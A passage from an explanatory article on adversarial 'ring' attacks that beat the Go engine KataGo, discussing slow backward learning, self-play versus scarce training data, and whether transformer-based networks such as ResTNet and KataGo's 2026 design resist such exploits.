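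Wu also explained why the patch took so long to work. The network first learns to recognise a doomed ring shortly before its capture, when a search can reach the outcome. Searches from slightly earlier positions then reach positions that the network now judges correctly, so the next network learns those earlier positions too, and the process repeats with each generation. Early in the patch, Wu reported that most of the improvement was in positions close to the capture. He predicted that an attacker who made the capture unavoidable much earlier could still win.

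Pelrine's games fit this prediction, since he won by hiding the danger until it was too late. But slow backward learning cannot fully explain the weakness. If it did, a network that had learned to handle one ring would handle a similar one equally well at the same distance from capture. But KataGo beat the adversaries it had trained against and lost to new ones that placed a different shape inside the ring. This may be why adding positions to KataGo's training fixed the flying dagger, which is a particular opening, but not the ring weakness, which comes in many forms.

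### Was self-play to blame?

Convolutions are not the sole cause, and Tseng and colleagues suggest that self-play, in which neither side sets out to build rings, is a likely cause. The experiments are consistent with this, but none compared self-play with another training method. Tseng and colleagues also did not try PSRO or DeepNash, which aim for policies that are hard to exploit, on this problem.

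A later experiment suggests that self-play is not necessary for the error. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, trained two Go networks on a million games between strong human players, without self-play. They then started 30 games from each of 24 positions that contained a ring. The original adversary beat the purely convolutional network in 70 per cent of these games.

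Large rings are rare in both human games and self-play. A shortage of rings in the training data would therefore explain more of the results than self-play alone would. Self-play may matter mainly because it never corrects the shortage. A similar shortage could also explain the gift attack, if the positions that make a gift disastrous are just as rare, but nobody has shown this.

### From ResTNet to KataGo's transformers

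Ju and colleagues' second network, ResTNet, did much better from the same positions, losing 24 per cent of the games and predicting more accurately which stones would survive. It has one transformer block after every two or three convolutional blocks, so that it can recognise local patterns before it relates distant parts of the board. On a 9-by-9 board, networks of this type also played better than purely convolutional ones, while a network made only of transformer blocks played much worse. Transformer blocks may therefore still help against rings, despite the vision transformer's failure.

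But the test used a fixed adversary, trained against KataGo rather than ResTNet. KataGo's May 2023 network had also beaten that adversary in 94 per cent of full games, before an adapted version of the adversary won 47 per cent. ResTNet has to withstand an adversary adapted to it before anyone can call it robust. The 720 games also began from only 24 positions, so they provide less independent evidence than 720 games from different positions would.

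KataGo released a new network design based on transformers in summer 2026, according to *Transformers are here*, an announcement from AI Sensei, a Go analysis service that uses the networks. AI Sensei reports much stronger analysis at nearly the same speed, with fewer misreadings of complicated fights. These reported gains are in ordinary play, where KataGo was already superhuman when the ring attack beat it. Finding out whether the new networks are also harder to exploit would require training an adversary against them.
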